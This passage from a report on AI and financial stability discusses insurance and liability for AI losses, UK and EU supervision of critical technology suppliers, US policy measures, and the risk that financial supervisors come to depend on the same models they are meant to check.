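If many insurers suddenly excluded AI losses from their policies, harm could spread to firms that the original failure never touched, even if users didn't abandon AI. Trout and colleagues note that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. They warn that an AI disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars of GDP if it set off a recession and insurers pulled out in the same way. That is a worst case, and some of the report's contributors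 work for companies that sell insurance, including one that specialises in AI.

For the largest disasters, Trout and colleagues suggest government guarantees, an insurance fund that AI developers would own together, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Governments and bond investors can bear a loss that would ruin a single insurer, but they still have to estimate its probability. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that insurers who take on too much AI risk could cause a crisis themselves.

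Cecchetti and colleagues also propose making AI providers bear part of the losses they cause, much as lenders expect homebuyers to make a down payment. This would encourage providers to be careful, but only if the law made clear who is responsible for an AI system's mistakes. Full liability could backfire, because a provider that owed every customer compensation after a long outage might go bankrupt, and its customers would lose the service for good.

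### Which suppliers do regulators supervise?

Most AI providers aren't banks, so bank regulators have usually regulated them only through the rules for their bank customers. Britain and the EU now supervise some technology suppliers directly, but none of those suppliers is a specialist AI developer.

In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The first four designations, which took effect on 13 July 2026, covered the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November, and the government expects the total to remain small (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Regulators can demand information from these companies,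 assess how well they would cope with disruption, and make and enforce rules for them, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*.

This oversight covers only services that matter to the whole financial system, and the government's July announcement named the companies but not the services. Google sells its Gemini models through its cloud business, so some AI may fall within the regime. OpenAI and Anthropic are not covered, at least as companies. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) quotes Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, as saying that such suppliers "can introduce new forms of systemic risk" as financial firms come to depend on them. Firms remain responsible for managing the risks from their suppliers.

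*The AI Resilience Gap* traces the Bank's growing concern. In April 2025 its Financial Policy Committee said that dependence on a few outside suppliers of models and infrastructure could threaten the whole financial system, and the Financial Stability Board reached similar conclusions internationally. In May 2026 the Bank, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury warned in a joint statement that the most advanced AI models are already better than skilled people at carrying out cyber attacks. The statement introduced no new rules, and the FCA has said that it doesn't plan any specifically for AI.

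The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to manage technology risks, report incidents, test their systems and control their dependence on suppliers. European authorities can supervise critical suppliers directly, and in November 2025 they designated 19 as critical. National Technology's *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names European arms of Bloomberg, IBM, Orange and the London Stock Exchange Group among them, as well as the big cloud companies. Cecchetti and colleagues wrote that DORA covers these suppliers only for their cloud computing, but the list suggests a wider reach. They also objected that DORA aims to keep services running and doesn't address the risks that suppliers create for the whole system.

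Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December expected specialist AI developers to meet the criteria for designation under DORA. Marc Andries, who directs DORA oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest, but nobody gave a timetable. Designation would let European authorities investigate and inspect a provider, recommend changes and, in some circumstances, impose financial penalties. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control the authorities have over American cloud companies, although the list of designated providers includes some of their EU subsidiaries. The same doubts would apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are also American.

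The EU regulates AI developers as such under a separate law, the AI Act. In August 2026 the European Commission used its enforcement powers for the first time, demanding information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A provider could answer those questions well and still have no plan for keeping its customers running during a long outage.

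The United States has no equivalent public list of critical AI suppliers. Federal agencies can examine some companies that provide services to banks, but Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that the agencies spent the year leaving AI agents out of their guidance, while state attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite. Other American measures deal mainly with dangerous models. A presidential order of June 2026 set up government reviews of advanced models before release, but developers take part voluntarily, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. In July the administration was considering an independent body to check models' safety (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). The White House announced an agreement with AI companies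 in September, but PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) reports that it leaves enforcement to the companies.

Direct supervision would be especially useful for finding suppliers that several AI companies share. After Claude, Grok and ChatGPT failed on 3 September 2026, customers could only guess whether the services shared a data centre or another supplier. A regulator that supervised all three companies could ask each for a list of its suppliers and compare the lists, without publishing details that might help an attacker.

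British regulators are asking for views until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical third parties, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). Charging these suppliers would spare taxpayers, but the suppliers could pass the cost on to the banks.

### Supervisors who use the same models

Supervisors may come to depend on the models they are supposed to check. Suppose a bank uses one company's model to assess loans and its supervisor uses a rival's model to look for bad assessments. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier support desk example, the supervisor's model will miss about half of the bank's mistakes. If both use the same model, it may miss nearly all of them. In an outage, the supervisor could also lose its tools when it most needs to know which banks are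 in trouble.

Supervisors who use commercial AI could become too dependent on what the industry tells them. Cecchetti and colleagues compare this with the years before 2008, when banks often knew far more than their supervisors about the risks of complex financial contracts. They say supervisors would ideally build their own AI systems.

That would be expensive for supervisors, who have tight budgets and compete with banks, hedge funds and technology companies for the same specialists. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that EU authorities pool their money and staff, which would spread the cost but could leave them all missing the same risks. A cheaper precaution is for each authority to check a random sample of its AI system's conclusions by hand, so that it learns how often the system is wrong and keeps examiners who can work without it.
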